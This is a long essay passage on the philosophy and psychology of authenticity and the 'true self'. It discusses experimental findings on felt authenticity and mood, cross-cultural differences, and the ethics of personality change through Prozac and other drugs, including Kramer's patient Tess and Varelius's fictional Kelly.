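How well a motive fits the whole person, as Arpaly and Schroeder propose, is a reasonable candidate for a test of authenticity. An observer can judge the fit from what someone has said and done, and can admit that an ugly motive passes, as William's contempt for his family may. The test also doesn't assume that people have a hidden part that is good by nature, which the psychologists find the hardest part of the ordinary idea to believe. Observers would no doubt be biased in applying the test, but they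 could argue about the evidence.

The experiments are also less damaging than the debunking argument assumes, because they gave participants so little evidence. Someone who knows only that a stranger stopped being a bad father has to fill in the rest from his general beliefs about people. Greene made a related point to Knobe about the size of the claim. A shop may sell more mattresses by promising a tenth of its takings to charity, but nobody would conclude that people buy mattresses to help the poor. Likewise, an observer's values may affect a true-self attribution without fully explaining it. The case of the boss who changed for the worse supports Greene. But participants still divided by politics over the two Marks, even though they were told a fair amount about the Marks' beliefs and feelings.

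Someone could also accept that "true self" is an evaluative term and deny that this is a bias. Knobe suggests that people think of one another's essence as they think of a rock band's. A fan who says that the Rolling Stones' later records betray what the band is about means that the earlier records contain what was most valuable in it, not that its essence is a component of the band. In Knobe's view, people make the same kind of judgement about a person but mistake it for discovering a part inside him that sends out signals.

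This would explain the results well, but it does not show that the true self has authority. If "the real Pierpont" means what is best in Pierpont, the phrase expresses the observer's opinion of him, much as Feldman and Hazlett thought the smoker's "true self" was just a better self. The observer may be right, and if so, he has a reason to encourage that side of Pierpont. But the reason is that this side is good, and he should defend his encouragement on those terms.

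### Both sides of Pierpont

Erler thinks that Pierpont's faith and his attraction to men both define who he is, so it is a mistake to choose between the two readings. In the same way, a shy person who badly wants company is both shy and sociable. Erler argues that observers should identify the true self by standards that don't depend on what they approve of, so someone's true self could include racism or opportunism. Values matter later, when one asks what authenticity requires. Erler suggests that it requires being true to the valuable features of oneself.

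The first half of this seems right, and Arpaly and Schroeder's test supports it. Pierpont's attraction to men survived years of effort to get rid of it. His faith gave him his work and his public life. Both are about as deep as a motive can be, although they don't fit comfortably together. Telling him that one of them isn't really his contradicts the evidence.

The second half brings back the observers' disagreement, since Pierpont's friends differ over which of his features are valuable, but this is at least a disagreement they can discuss. Authenticity still matters, because a feature has to be his as well as good. If Pierpont has never wanted to marry a woman and have children, somebody who admires fatherhood can't say that he would be true to himself by doing so.

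If both motives are his, authenticity doesn't settle which should win, and Pierpont has to decide. Observers' values also affect their judgement of his autonomy, which might seem a safer source of authority because they can ask whether he made up his own mind without asking who he is. In Cullen's experiment, participants who disapproved of homosexuality blamed the friends, the wine or the quarrel with the father, the kinds of influence that make people doubt whether someone governed himself. Varying what participants knew about how far Mark's behaviour depended on his circumstances had no clear effect on the explanations they preferred. People who disapproved of a woman's abortion or a conversion to Islam also tended to blame circumstances, and both liberals and conservatives explained support for the other side's politics more by circumstances than by the supporter's own agency.

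Judgments about emotional actions follow a similar pattern. Knobe describes a study by David Pizarro and colleagues in which people blamed a man less for smashing a car's windows in a fit of rage than for doing so after calm thought. But they praised a woman just as much for giving her jacket to a homeless man out of overwhelming compassion as for doing so after thinking it over. Observers are apparently quicker to notice a loss of control when they dislike what follows.

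A fair judgment of Pierpont's autonomy has to rest on factors that would count whichever way he decided. If he joined the movement because somebody promised that it would end his attraction to men, he relied on a promise it could not keep, which is a defect in his decision even to someone who shares his faith. It also matters whether he could leave without losing his income and all his friends, and whether a man leaving his church for a lover would face similar pressure from the other side. Swapping the desires, as Knobe does with Sandra, is a useful check. Someone who thinks that Pierpont's religious upbringing disqualifies his faith should ask whether they would say the same of a man who was raised to be tolerant and was struggling against disgust.

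A friend who thinks there is nothing wrong with loving men can still tell Pierpont so and explain why he thinks the church is mistaken. Pierpont can answer that from scripture or from his own experience. It is much harder for him to answer someone who tells him that, deep down, he already agrees.

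## The introvert who feels most himself when outgoing: measuring felt authenticity

Pierpont might tell both friends that he, not they, knows when he is being himself. Psychologists call a person's sense of being himself felt authenticity, and they measure it by asking him. In the best-known study, published in 2010, the psychologists William Fleeson and Joshua Wilt found that introverts feel more like themselves when they act like extraverts.

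### Quiet hours and talkative hours

Fleeson and Wilt first measured their participants on the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. They then repeatedly asked participants how they had just been behaving and how authentic they had just felt. Participants rated statements such as "I was my true self during the last 20 minutes" (quoted by Sedikides, Slabu and colleagues). This method, called experience sampling, lets researchers compare someone's talkative hours with their quiet hours without relying on their memory of how they felt last month.

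Fleeson and Wilt found in three studies that people felt more authentic when they were outgoing, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual, whether or not this matched their own description of their traits (summarised in Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Approaching the true self*). They did not find the difference we would expect if people felt authentic when they behaved in line with their traits, with introverts feeling most themselves when quiet and extraverts when talkative. Wake Forest University's *Psychologist William Fleeson publishes new research on being authentic* (2010) gives the example of a shy man who is very sociable at a party. He is likely to report showing his true self, and Fleeson doesn't think he is faking.

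Bell Cooper, Sherman and colleagues tested the idea of matching more thoroughly in *Feeling Good and Authentic*. They gave 210 students in Florida a personality questionnaire, then texted them a link to a short survey eight times a day for a week, and collected 8,318 usable reports. For each report they compared the student's whole pattern of behaviour with his whole pattern of traits. For example, someone who is by nature more sociable than hard-working matched his traits when his behaviour at that moment was also more sociable than hard-working.

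Matching made very little difference. When a student went from no match to a close one (a correlation of about .76), his felt authenticity rose by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. It rose by 0.33 points with each extra point of happiness and by 0.39 with each extra point of feeling good about himself.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a person's true self consists of his personality traits. Either the shy man is wrong about when he is being himself, or being himself does not require being shy. The second answer is more plausible than it sounds. Calling him an introvert means that he is outgoing less often than most people, not that he is never outgoing, and we learn little from it about what he loves or believes. Arpaly and Schroeder asked how well a motive fits a person's other beliefs and desires. A quiet man may care a great deal about his friends and show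 it better on the evenings when he talks to them. Bell Cooper and colleagues allow that felt authenticity may depend on consistency with goals, values or needs, which they did not measure.

### Mostly a good mood

A simpler explanation is that people enjoy themselves when they are outgoing, and feel authentic when they enjoy themselves. Fleeson and Wilt considered this in 2010 and thought their evidence went against it. But *Why is authenticity associated with being and acting extraverted?* (Wilt, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies of how much of the link between outgoing behaviour and felt authenticity disappears once good mood is taken into account. The share was 29 per cent in a comparison of people's general traits, 38 per cent among 97 students who met weekly for group activities such as playing Twister and discussing a painting, and 87 and 86 per cent in two studies of everyday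 life.

In one of the everyday studies, Wilt and colleagues told 147 adults how to behave for a week. Half were to be bold, talkative and assertive with other people, and half modest, calm and quiet. Following instructions didn't spoil the effect, though the researchers had expected that it might. In both everyday studies, good mood explained nearly all of the link between acting outgoing and feeling authentic, for introverts and extraverts alike.

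This does not mean that introverts should always act outgoing. The same trial had already found drawbacks for strong introverts, including bad moods, tiredness and lost authenticity. According to Jarrett's article for the British Psychological Society's digest, *“Act more like an extravert” intervention has “wholly positive” benefits for many*, the researchers thought a gentler version might reduce these drawbacks. The two results are compatible because an introvert may feel more like himself when he is lively than when he is quiet, yet feel less like himself after a week of having to be lively all the time.

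Traits also matter more for some kinds of behaviour than for others. *Testing Trait-State Isomorphism in a New Domain* reports an experiment in which one group did daily tasks that called for openness to new ideas and experiences. On average the group felt no more authentic than a control group, but its naturally more open members felt more authentic than its less open ones. In *Trait agreeableness moderates the relationship between induced state agreeableness and feeling states*, Leikas (2025) prompted 74 people to be agreeable for four days and conscientious for another four. Naturally agreeable people felt better and less stressed after being agreeable than others did, but naturally conscientious people had no such advantage after being conscientious. Leikas measured mood and stress, not authenticity, but she notes that nearly all the experiments so far have concerned extraversion. Being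 sociable makes most people happy, so the drawbacks of acting out of character may be hardest to see with that trait.

### Thinking well of what one does

Jongman-Sereno and Leary (2016), in *Self-perceived Authenticity is Contaminated by the Valence of One's Behavior*, tested whether people's sense of acting authentically depends on whether they approve of what they did. Participants named one of their good or bad characteristics, described a time when they had acted on it, and rated how authentic the action had been. If a man says he is both generous and vain, he should be equally himself when he gives money away and when he admires himself in the mirror. But participants rated the good actions as more authentic. In the second experiment, participants imagined good and bad actions that they did or did not genuinely want to perform, and again rated the good ones as more authentic.

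Guenther and colleagues (2023) argue that people feel authentic when they see themselves in a flattering light, and that feeling authentic in turn makes them see themselves more flatteringly. Similarly, Rivera, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Liking Predicts Judgments of Authenticity in Real-Time Interactions* that observers call people authentic when they like them.

So a person's own reports share the bias of Pierpont's friends, who each took the side of him they approved of to be the real man. But the friends' values distorted their judgement of somebody else, whereas a man who feels most himself when he is generous may be correctly reporting that he wants to stand for generosity. Some results fit this reading. After Bell Cooper and colleagues controlled for happiness and self-esteem, being outgoing no longer went with feeling authentic, but being honest, agreeable, conscientious or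 open still did.

Hicks, Needy and colleagues (2026) propose in *Self-integrity and experiential fluency as unique cues to subjective authenticity* that people rely on two separate cues to feel authentic. One is a reflective judgement that what they are doing fits the values they care most about. The other is a sense of ease when they act naturally and without effort. Either cue can produce the feeling without the other. A woman who reports her employer's fraud may feel authentic though every step is hard, and a man chatting with old friends may feel authentic though nothing important is at stake. *Fluency as a Cue to Authenticity* (2026) likewise proposes that people may infer from ease alone that they are being themselves. If so, a rating of "true to myself" can reflect either a judgement about values or a sense of ease, and researchers who collect only the rating can't tell which.

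### What the questionnaires ask

The questionnaires for authenticity as a lasting characteristic are longer. Michael Kernis and Brian Goldman's 2006 inventory has 45 statements about how well a person knows himself, how fairly he judges himself, whether he acts on his own needs and values, and how open he is with people close to him. *Distilling the concept of authenticity* (Sedikides and Schlegel, 2024) describes how dissatisfaction with this sprawling list led Alex Wood and colleagues to produce a 12-statement scale in 2008. The table gives an example from each of the scale's three parts, with the correlations that *The Authenticity Scale* reports from a trial of a Russian version.

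| Part of the Wood scale | Example | Self-esteem | Depression | Mental well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic living | "I always stand by what I believe in" | .43 | −.43 | .38 |
| Accepting external influence | "I usually do what other people tell me to do" | −.32 | .25 | −.22 |
| Self-alienation | "I don't know how I really feel inside" | −.55 | .52 | −.34 |

The middle part comes closer to measuring independence than authenticity. Nai Nai's younger relatives mostly did what their elders told them, and they would lose points for it even though some of them may have been expressing exactly who they are. The part about self-alienation has a different weakness. Depressed people often say that they don't know what they feel, so some of this part's large correlation with depression may arise because the two questionnaires measure the same distress.

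A harder problem is that people may be unable to answer such questions accurately. Kernis and Goldman treat judging oneself without bias as part of authenticity, but people who think they do this may be flattering themselves. In one experiment that Sedikides and Schlegel describe, the participants who rated their view of themselves as least biased also listed the most good qualities. Jongman-Sereno and Leary (2020) asked people why some of their behaviour felt inauthentic and then challenged the reasons. The participants came to feel more authentic, although their past behaviour had not changed. They seem to have started with a demanding standard of authenticity and then relaxed it.

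*The Enigma of Being Yourself* (Jongman-Sereno and Leary, 2019) criticises the concept of authenticity as well as the scales used to measure it, and notes that researchers disagree about how to define authenticity and whether it is always desirable. *Authenticity under Fire*, in Scientific American, raises the related objection that nearly everything people do on purpose reflects some genuine part of them. Roy Baumeister had gone further in 1995, when he called the true self a falsehood (cited in Rivera, Christy and colleagues, 2019).

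The objection from purposeful action overlooks that a person can want some things much more deeply than others. A man who laughs at his boss's jokes to keep his job is acting on a wish of his own, but it still makes sense to ask whether his laughter expresses his friendliness or only his fear. Baumeister's denial would be a more serious problem, but people's bias about their own true selves doesn't establish it, any more than the bias of Pierpont's friends did.

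### Feeling authentic and feeling well

In a meta-analysis of 75 studies with about 36,500 participants, Anna Sutton (2020) found an average correlation of .40 between authenticity and well-being. That is substantial for psychology and about the size of the correlations in the Russian data. But most studies in the meta-analysis measured both by questioning the same person at the same time, and good moods raise felt authenticity, so the correlation can't show that being true to oneself makes people happy.

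Researchers have tried to avoid this by measuring authenticity without asking people whether they feel it. Rivera and colleagues report mixed results from studies that counted people as authentic if they behaved consistently across roles and situations. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* instead compared the personality that 10,560 Facebook users described in a questionnaire with the one that a computer inferred from their likes or status updates. Users whose two profiles were closer reported greater satisfaction with life. This is better evidence than asking people how authentic they feel, but it may only show that contented people don't bother to present an idealised version of themselves online.

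*Development of a pragmatic and brief wellbeing tool for public health promotion* (January 2026) examines which questions are worth including in a short health survey. Questions about authenticity added almost nothing to predictions of self-reported health and only a little to predictions of life satisfaction.

### Whether feeling free and feeling authentic go together

Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory joins authenticity and autonomy, which the nurse's case separated. According to the theory, people need to feel that they act willingly, are competent, and are close to others. Ryan also worked on the four-country study of cultural practices, which counted people as autonomous if they acted for reasons they endorsed. Self-determination researchers call a goal authentic on the same grounds, when someone pursues it because he enjoys it or believes in it.

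Sheldon, Ryan and colleagues (1997), in *Trait Self and True Self*, found that college students described their personalities differently from role to role, and that these differences were related to how authentic they felt in each role. Later experiments support the claim that feeling free and feeling authentic are linked. Sedikides and Schlegel report that people felt less authentic after researchers weakened their belief in free will, and that students who weren't sure why they were pursuing their studies later felt less authentic too. People also judged their own acts of self-control to be more authentic than their impulsive ones, but judged other people's acts the opposite way.

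But the experiments link felt authenticity to the belief that one acted freely. Sedikides and Schlegel describe a study in which people found their behaviour less authentic when researchers led them to think that outside pressure had caused it. This happened even though the researchers planted the idea after the decision and it did not reflect how the decision had come about. So people can lose the feeling of authenticity without losing any autonomy. Presumably they can also feel fully authentic when others have steered them without their noticing, as Dworkin's addict would after being conditioned to love his habit.

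The two feelings also diverge when people give up control gladly. The adults whom Wilt and colleagues told to be outgoing felt authentic in their outgoing hours, even though they were following instructions. Bonnie Le and Emily Impett reported in 2013 that people who define themselves strongly through their relationships felt authentic when they hid their unhappiness about a sacrifice for a partner. They would score as inauthentic on a scale that measures whether people say what they feel, but they probably felt that being a good partner was who they were.

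### Different with one's parents than with one's friends

The idea that a person should be the same everywhere may be more Western than universal. In 2002 the psychologist Eunkook Suh compared Korean and American students. The Koreans described themselves as changing more from one relationship to another, and their well-being depended less on being consistent. Tammy English and Serena Chen found a similar difference within the United States in 2011. European Americans who saw themselves as very different with their parents than with their friends felt less authentic, but East Asian Americans did not. East Asian Americans did feel less authentic when they saw themselves as changing over time within the same relationship. They apparently expected to differ between relationships but to stay the same within each one.

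Moving between roles can therefore be a way of being oneself, but moving between cultures often feels less comfortable. *The impact of cultural frame switching on wellbeing*, a review published in 2025, reports an experiment in which bicultural people who had switched from one culture's ways to the other's rated their authenticity at 4.37 on average, against 5.29 in a control group. *The Potential Cost of Cultural Fit* links this drop in authenticity to Western settings, where people expect consistency. Sedikides and Schlegel describe work in which bicultural people felt authentic when following cultural norms if they experienced their two cultures as compatible, but not if they experienced them as conflicting.

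There is less evidence on whether East Asians share the pattern Fleeson and Wilt found. Ching and colleagues (2014) prompted students in five countries, including China and Japan, to report their behaviour and mood, and outgoing behaviour went with better mood there too. If good mood explains most of the link between being outgoing and feeling authentic, the pattern should also appear in those countries, but the study was about mood, not authenticity.

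### The archivist's job offer

Suppose the shy man at the party works in an archive, and a guest who has enjoyed talking to him offers him a job organising conferences. He is inclined to accept, because he has seldom felt so much like himself as he did that evening. He can hardly be wrong that he felt that way. He was cheerful and at ease, people liked him, and he was pleased with how he behaved. Those are reasons to consider the job even if he has no true self. Feeling like himself gives him a further reason only if the feeling also reflects something he cares about, and he can't learn that from one evening.

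He can find out more by changing the conditions. If he still feels like himself while calming an angry speaker on a dreary day, his good mood and the guests' approval can't be the whole explanation. He could also ask himself whether he felt authentic because talking was easy or because it let him do something he believes in, such as helping strangers understand one another. The results for strong introverts in the week-long trial give him a reason to try the work for a month before giving up the archive.

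He can't tell from the feeling whether he made up his own mind. If the guest had arranged the whole evening to recruit him and told everybody to laugh at his jokes, he would have felt just as authentic. His preference for the job would then be weaker evidence of what he wants than he supposes, and he would have good reason to be angry if he found out.

Failing to feel authentic on a single occasion would not count for much either. Huck felt relieved after resolving to turn Jim in and miserable after protecting him. Nama felt uncomfortable in her veil at first and uncomfortable without it later, so her discomfort reflected what she was used to at the time.

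Persistent alienation deserves more attention. If the archivist has felt for years that he is acting a part at work, his friends have a reason to help him look for another job, even if he can't explain what is wrong. But they should also ask whether he feels the same at home and with them. If he does, he may be depressed, and a different job is unlikely to be enough.

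## Tess on Prozac: a drug that makes someone feel like herself

The archivist can test his feeling by trying the conference job for a month. Tess, a patient of the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer, was bolder for nine months on Prozac, then went back to how she had been before, so she had experienced both ways of being. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), Kramer describes how she came to think that the bolder person was really her.

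Tess was the eldest of ten children and grew up in the poorest housing project in her city, where she was physically and sexually abused. When she was twelve, her alcoholic father died and her mother fell into a depression from which she never recovered. Tess took over the family and eventually saw her nine siblings into steady jobs and marriages. In business she became known for reviving struggling companies. But she went from one abusive married man to another, and in her early thirties, after a man called Jim rejected her in favour of his wife, she became clinically depressed.

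Kramer first gave Tess imipramine, an older antidepressant. A month later she was sleeping and eating normally, and she told him, "I am myself again." She no longer met the criteria for depression, but she sobbed whenever he mentioned Jim, and in a labour dispute she took the union leaders' attacks personally. Kramer feared a relapse and switched her to Prozac, which had just come on the market. Within weeks she was going on three dates a weekend. She stopped thinking about Jim, stood up to the union, earned a large pay rise and moved further from her mother than she had ever lived. She came off the drug after about nine months and at first did well. Eight months later, with new union negotiations under way, she told Kramer, "I'm not myself."

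As Kramer noticed, Tess may have been using opposite words for the same condition. She was inhibited and subdued both after imipramine treatment and after she stopped taking Prozac, but she felt like herself only the first time. The most likely explanation is that she was comparing her state with acute depression the first time and with life on Prozac the second. Her words therefore show which of two lives she sided with after trying both, but not that Prozac had uncovered a true self that was there all along.

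Tess also had a ready-made way of describing the change. In *Enhancement Technologies and the Modern Self* (2011), the bioethicist Carl Elliott quotes Ricky Williams, an American football player and paid spokesman for the maker of the antidepressant Paxil, who said that treatment let him act "like the real Ricky Williams". The company advertised Paxil with the words "reveal the person". Elliott points out that people describe stimulants, cosmetic surgery and anti-ageing treatments in the same way. He thinks such talk expresses a moral aspiration and doesn't literally describe what a drug does.

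### The accountant in Downers Grove

Elliott's main worry about antidepressants is that they may make people comfortable in lives that ought to trouble them. In 1998 he imagined an accountant in Downers Grove, Illinois, who looks at his lawn mower and his house in the suburbs and wonders whether this is all there is. His psychiatrist diagnoses depression and prescribes Prozac, and soon he is at peace with his life. If some other life would have fulfilled him, the drug has removed the discomfort that might have led him to look for it.

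Elliott made the point more generally in a session of the President's Council on Bioethics, published as *Enhancement 4* (2002). He borrowed the novelist Walker Percy's example of two men in Short Hills, New Jersey, who both have rewarding jobs and good relationships. One feels at home and the other feels homeless. By a psychiatrist's questionnaire, the man who feels at home is plainly better off. But Percy thought some situations call for alienation, so the unhappy man may be "a person in a predicament" rather than a patient.

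In *Is Authenticity Coherent?* (2023), Neil Levy asks why the model of an inauthentic person is always a suburban accountant. The question is fair, because some accountants love their work and their suburban lives. Erler's *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change* (2013) gives the example of Juan, a Colombian who could have trained for a job in the city but chose to farm as his parents did, and has never regretted it. Nothing about Juan's life is original, but it suits him. Elliott's accountant is living inauthentically only if his unease comes from neglecting something he cares about. If it comes from bad sleep or an inherited tendency to gloom, the drug hasn't taken any insight from him.

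Elliott's worry doesn't fit Tess well. On Prozac she lost interest in men like Jim. If the drug had instead made her content to wait for him, it would have reconciled her to a life that was hurting her. The worry applies better to her relations with her family. She stopped feeling a heightened responsibility for injured people, and she found this "loss of seriousness" a relief. Kramer wondered whether he had given her a pill that cured warm-heartedness. She went on working in the housing projects, but kept more time for herself.

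### Choosing a temperament

The philosopher David DeGrazia would see nothing to apologise for in Tess's decision. He argues in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000) that a person can be true to herself while transforming herself, because part of living is deciding who to become. Erler sets out the exact conditions DeGrazia later gave for this moderate form of the self-creation view. A person acts autonomously if she does what she prefers to do, identifies with that preference, and would not feel alienated from the influences behind it if she thought about them carefully. To be authentic, she must also be honest with herself and others about who she is. DeGrazia gives the example of an East Coast schoolboy who fails this last condition by putting on a southern accent to impress a girl from Louisiana.

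Tess seems to meet these conditions. She discussed the decision with Kramer, she wanted what the drug gave her, and she told her friends she was taking it. The condition about influences would be harder to meet in some workplaces. In The Carlat Report's *Looking Back on Prozac*, Kramer said he saw an eerie match between the drug's effects and what American culture demanded, since it made women more assertive and men quicker to decide. In the President's Council on Bioethics' *Enhancement 3* (2002), he imagined a boss telling a salesman not to come back until his medication level was adequate. If Tess's employer had said this to her, she might well have felt alienated from her wish for the drug.

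DeGrazia also replies to Elliott that if the accountant doesn't identify with his sense of alienation, it isn't part of his identity, so he betrays nothing by getting rid of it. But Huck didn't identify with his sympathy for Jim either, and it represented him better than the principles he approved of. A person may disown a feeling merely because it is unpleasant, and the accountant might later wish he had listened to his alienation.

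Levy (2011) holds that Prozac can serve authenticity even if the true self already exists and a person has to find it, so defenders of the drug don't need to refute that view. He compares people who take it with transgender people who say that surgery allowed them to become who they already were. Many people who believe in self-discovery accept that description. If they are right, a person who looks inward may find that she needs to change, and a depressed person might become who she is by taking Prozac.

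Erler (2012), in *One Man's Authenticity is Another Man's Betrayal*, concedes that drugs can promote authenticity on either view, but he argues that we still need to choose between the views. In his thesis he explains the difficulty with two invented people. One is a sociable, funny woman whose harsh parents left her convinced that nobody would like her. Prozac removes her shyness, and she starts telling the jokes she used to keep to herself. It is natural to say that she has become who she already was. The other is a quiet man who has always dreamed of hosting a comedy club. He has no hidden liveliness, prefers small groups and thinks before he speaks. If a drug makes him outgoing, he has become who he wanted to be rather than who he already was. A transgender woman had a sense of being a woman before her surgery, whereas the quiet man had only a wish to be outgoing before he took the drug.

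Tess is somewhere between them. Even when she was depressed, Kramer saw energy in her eyes and a measured sense of humour, and she had spent years inspiring other people at work. This suggests that some of her liveliness was already there. Her ease with criticism and her indifference to Jim look newer. The drug may have released some traits and added others, so we don't need a single verdict on all the changes.

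### Welcome changes that cost something

Erler thinks a change can be autonomous and honest and still betray the person who makes it. His hardest case is a gay man who sincerely accepts his religion's teaching that his desires are impure. The man undergoes a hypothetical therapy that replaces them with desires for women, and he is delighted. He may satisfy all of DeGrazia's conditions, yet many people would say he has betrayed himself. Erler thinks the main problem is a lack of self-respect, since the man treated a valuable part of himself as a defect.

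This verdict depends on judging the lost trait valuable, and Erler accepts that religious conservatives would reach the opposite one. The same disagreement divided Pierpont's friends. But Erler has a good reason for including value. He imagines a sadist who could take a pill that would make him kind. Even if cruelty is as deep in this man as anything else, he has no reason to preserve it. Erler therefore ties authenticity to a person's valuable features, as he did in Pierpont's case.

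His argument has some force against drugs for ordinary gloom. Melancholy people have written great plays and music, and dissatisfaction makes people try to improve things. Erler cites a 2007 study by Shigehiro Oishi, Ed Diener and colleagues in which the very happiest people did better than slightly less happy people in close relationships and volunteer work, but worse in income, education and political participation. No temperament is best for everything, so a person who changes temperament usually gives something up.

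Erler doesn't conclude that she should refuse. The quiet man may rightly take the drug as a last resort to pursue his dream, and his friends may have reason to regret the change but no grounds to criticise him. "Betrayal" is therefore too strong a word for most such cases, including Tess's. She lost some of the seriousness with which she had brought nine children through poverty, and Kramer had reason to miss it but no reason to want her to keep suffering for it.

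### Kelly approves of the new Kelly

Tess approved of what Prozac had done to her, but a sceptic will say that Prozac also produced her approval. Varelius (2019) examines this suspicion in *Can self-validating neuroenhancement be autonomous?*, using a fictional art director called Kelly. She uses a new brain technology to become more creative, quicker and more cheerful, and expects to stay the same in every other way. Instead, she comes to see the world differently and to want things she never expected to want. She is pleased with her new personality, but her husband, Larry, says she approves of it only because the procedure changed her.

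The philosopher Varelius takes his standard of autonomy from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who require adequate understanding as well as freedom from control by others. By this standard, Kelly's original decision was flawed because she didn't realise how much the procedure might change her. But she now knows exactly what it did, so her present approval is informed.

A more serious objection is that the procedure acted directly on Kelly's brain and bypassed her reasoning, which seems to make her approval a product of the machine and not her own. Varelius answers with Larry's history. A few years earlier, Larry gave up junk food, took up jogging and yoga, and began sleeping eight hours a night. Like Kelly, he became more creative, quicker and more cheerful, his personality changed in ways he hadn't foreseen, and he accepted the result because he had changed. Diet and sleep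 also bypass a person's reasoning, yet most people would say that Larry's approval is his own. His change was slower and took more effort, but he noticed it only after it had happened, so the slowness gave him no extra control. Varelius concludes that Kelly's approval can be autonomous if Larry's is.

He has shown that a physical cause doesn't by itself disqualify an approval. But Larry's complaint that Kelly approves "because the procedure changed her" could mean two things. The procedure may have altered her moods and interests, after which she looked at her life and judged it better. Or it may have made her approve of whatever it did, so that she would be just as pleased if it had made her cruel. Jogging doesn't make people approve of everything jogging has done to them, so Larry's history supports Kelly only on the first interpretation.

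Gordon (2022), in *Cognitive enhancement and authenticity*, builds on four conditions that David Wasserman and Matthew Liao proposed for authentic emotions in people who take drugs. The emotion should change when the facts change, leave room for other emotions, be in proportion to its object, and not alienate the person from her earlier self. Gordon adapts the first condition to beliefs, so that a belief is not authentic if a drug has fixed it so firmly that good evidence can't shift it. Suppose Larry points out that Kelly no longer visits her sister. If this can trouble her, her approval is a judgement she can revise. If nothing he could say would trouble her, she resembles the addict whose dealer conditioned him to love his habit, even though nobody set out to condition her.

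If she can be troubled, her approval shows that she is autonomous now, and Larry may not have her changed back against her will. But her approval doesn't make her earlier decision informed. If the clinic concealed the risk, it wronged her, however happy she is.

Whether her new life is authentic is a separate question. If authenticity requires only reflective endorsement, her life is already authentic, but so is the life of anyone whom a procedure has made content. Arpaly and Schroeder's test is how well a motive fits the whole person, so the answer depends on how many of her old concerns Kelly has kept. If she still loves Larry and her work and now has more energy for both, her new wishes connect with her old ones. If she has lost interest in everything she used to love, she governs her life, but it so far expresses very little of her. It may come to express her as she goes on living it,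 as Beauvoir described.

Varelius briefly considers Mike, who knew beforehand every way the procedure would change him. Mike approved before it could influence his judgement, as well as afterwards. Tess is closer to Mike than to Kelly, because she asked for Prozac again after eight months without it. Her memory of being on the drug shaped the request, but knowing what an option is like usually helps in deciding whether to choose it. She had also seen what the drug did to her friendships and her work. Her approval is therefore much better evidence than Kelly's, and she could stop again if she changed her mind.

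### What other people say about drugs and the self

Most people are warier than Tess about changing traits like confidence. In 2008 Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin reported that healthy young people were much more reluctant to take a drug that improved a trait they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than one that improved a less central trait, such as memory. When an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than enhancing them, they became more interested in changing fundamental traits and no longer preferred to change less central ones.

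"Enable" suggests that the self is already there, and "enhance" suggests that the drug adds to it, even when the pill is the same. People care whether a drug preserves who they are, but an advertiser can reassure them without evidence that it does. Patients hear these slogans too, which is another reason to be careful with statements like Tess's.

People who have taken such drugs disagree about what the drugs did to them. *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice* (2026) reports interviews with 31 patients from a trial of ways to help people come off antidepressants. The eight who had stopped said they felt more like themselves and valued having their emotions back. One of them, a single father, had found that the drug kept his feelings level, and he wanted them back partly so that his daughter would learn about emotions.

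*I want to live life, not just be in it!* (2025) is about people who chose to reduce or stop psychiatric drugs. One of them, Oliver, describes his medication as a "pressure cap holding down who I really am". Another, Hannah, knew that she loved her children and her partner but couldn't feel it. By Wasserman and Liao's conditions, her calm was inauthentic because it didn't respond to the people in front of her and left no room for other feelings. Hannah is a much better example of Elliott's worry than Tess is.

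These studies recruited people who wanted to stop or had tried to, so they can't show how common such experiences are. The eight would not include anyone who felt worse without the drug and went back to it. In *What helps and what hinders antidepressant discontinuation?* (2024), most patients said their antidepressant had worked, although some felt cut off from their emotions or their identity. Kramer's selection of patients is biased in the opposite direction, and he says that only a substantial minority of people on Prozac change as Tess did.

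Stimulants divide people in the same way. Erler describes interviews by Ineke Bolt and Maartje Schermer, published in 2009, with adults who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Some felt more themselves on medication. Others felt it took away a valuable part of them, and either gave it up or took it for work and stopped when they could. In an earlier study by Ilina Singh, mothers often justified medicating their sons by saying that the boy on medication was the real one. Taking a stimulant only at work is a reasonable compromise for an adult. But a young boy depends on his mother's view of who he is, and that view may be influenced by how much easier he is to live with on medication.

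### Where illness ends

Doctors and ethicists often say that treatment restores normal functioning and that enhancement goes beyond it. People tend to worry less about authenticity when a drug treats an illness, because the drug can restore an earlier self. This reasoning makes sense for a man who was cheerful until he was forty and then developed depression. Kramer used to tell patients that medication would return them to their former selves.

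Tess had no former self for Prozac to restore. On the drug she came to believe that she had been depressed all her life, so it had either cured a very long illness or replaced her temperament. Kramer coined the term "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for moving a person from one normal state to another that she or society prefers, and he couldn't decide whether it applied to her. When she asked to go back on the drug, he prescribed it. He could have told himself that she was relapsing, and perhaps she was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Making Peace With Prozac* (1993), he refused to prescribe it to an architect called Sam, who also preferred himself on the drug, and Sam got it from another doctor.

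Kramer described to the President's Council a case that fits the distinction even less well. A timid, low-spirited woman who has never been ill has an identical twin with the same temperament. The twin became depressed after a love affair, took medication and ended up bolder than she had ever been. The woman asks for the same drug. If the doctor refuses, he denies her a benefit that her twin got only by becoming depressed.

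Doctors can also move the line between illness and health through what Kramer called "diagnostic bracket creep", expanding the definition of an illness to include whatever a drug can change. There is some evidence that antidepressants affect healthy people, but the effects seem smaller than his stories suggest. Erler cites a 1998 experiment in which healthy volunteers on Paxil became less hostile and more cooperative, and a 2009 review that found no transformations as dramatic as the ones Kramer described. Some of the patients Kramer seemed to have enhanced may therefore have had unrecognised depression that the drug successfully treated.

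A diagnosis doesn't show that a trait is foreign to someone either, as the adults who missed having ADHD show. For authenticity, it matters more whether the person has an earlier life to compare with the present one. Illness affects autonomy more directly. Depression damages memory, concentration and hope, so a depressed patient may judge poorly when agreeing to a drug, while a healthy person who asks for one can think clearly. Kramer concluded that a healthy person might reasonably ask to accept more risk than she would if she were ill, though most people expect the opposite.

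Since Tess had no earlier life of that kind, the best evidence of what was hers is what she went on caring about after the drug changed her mood. She worked in the projects both before and after Prozac. She moved away from her mother but threw her a birthday party, and gave her a little red wagon in memory of the years when Tess had organised the children to wheel the family's washing past abandoned tenements to the laundromat.

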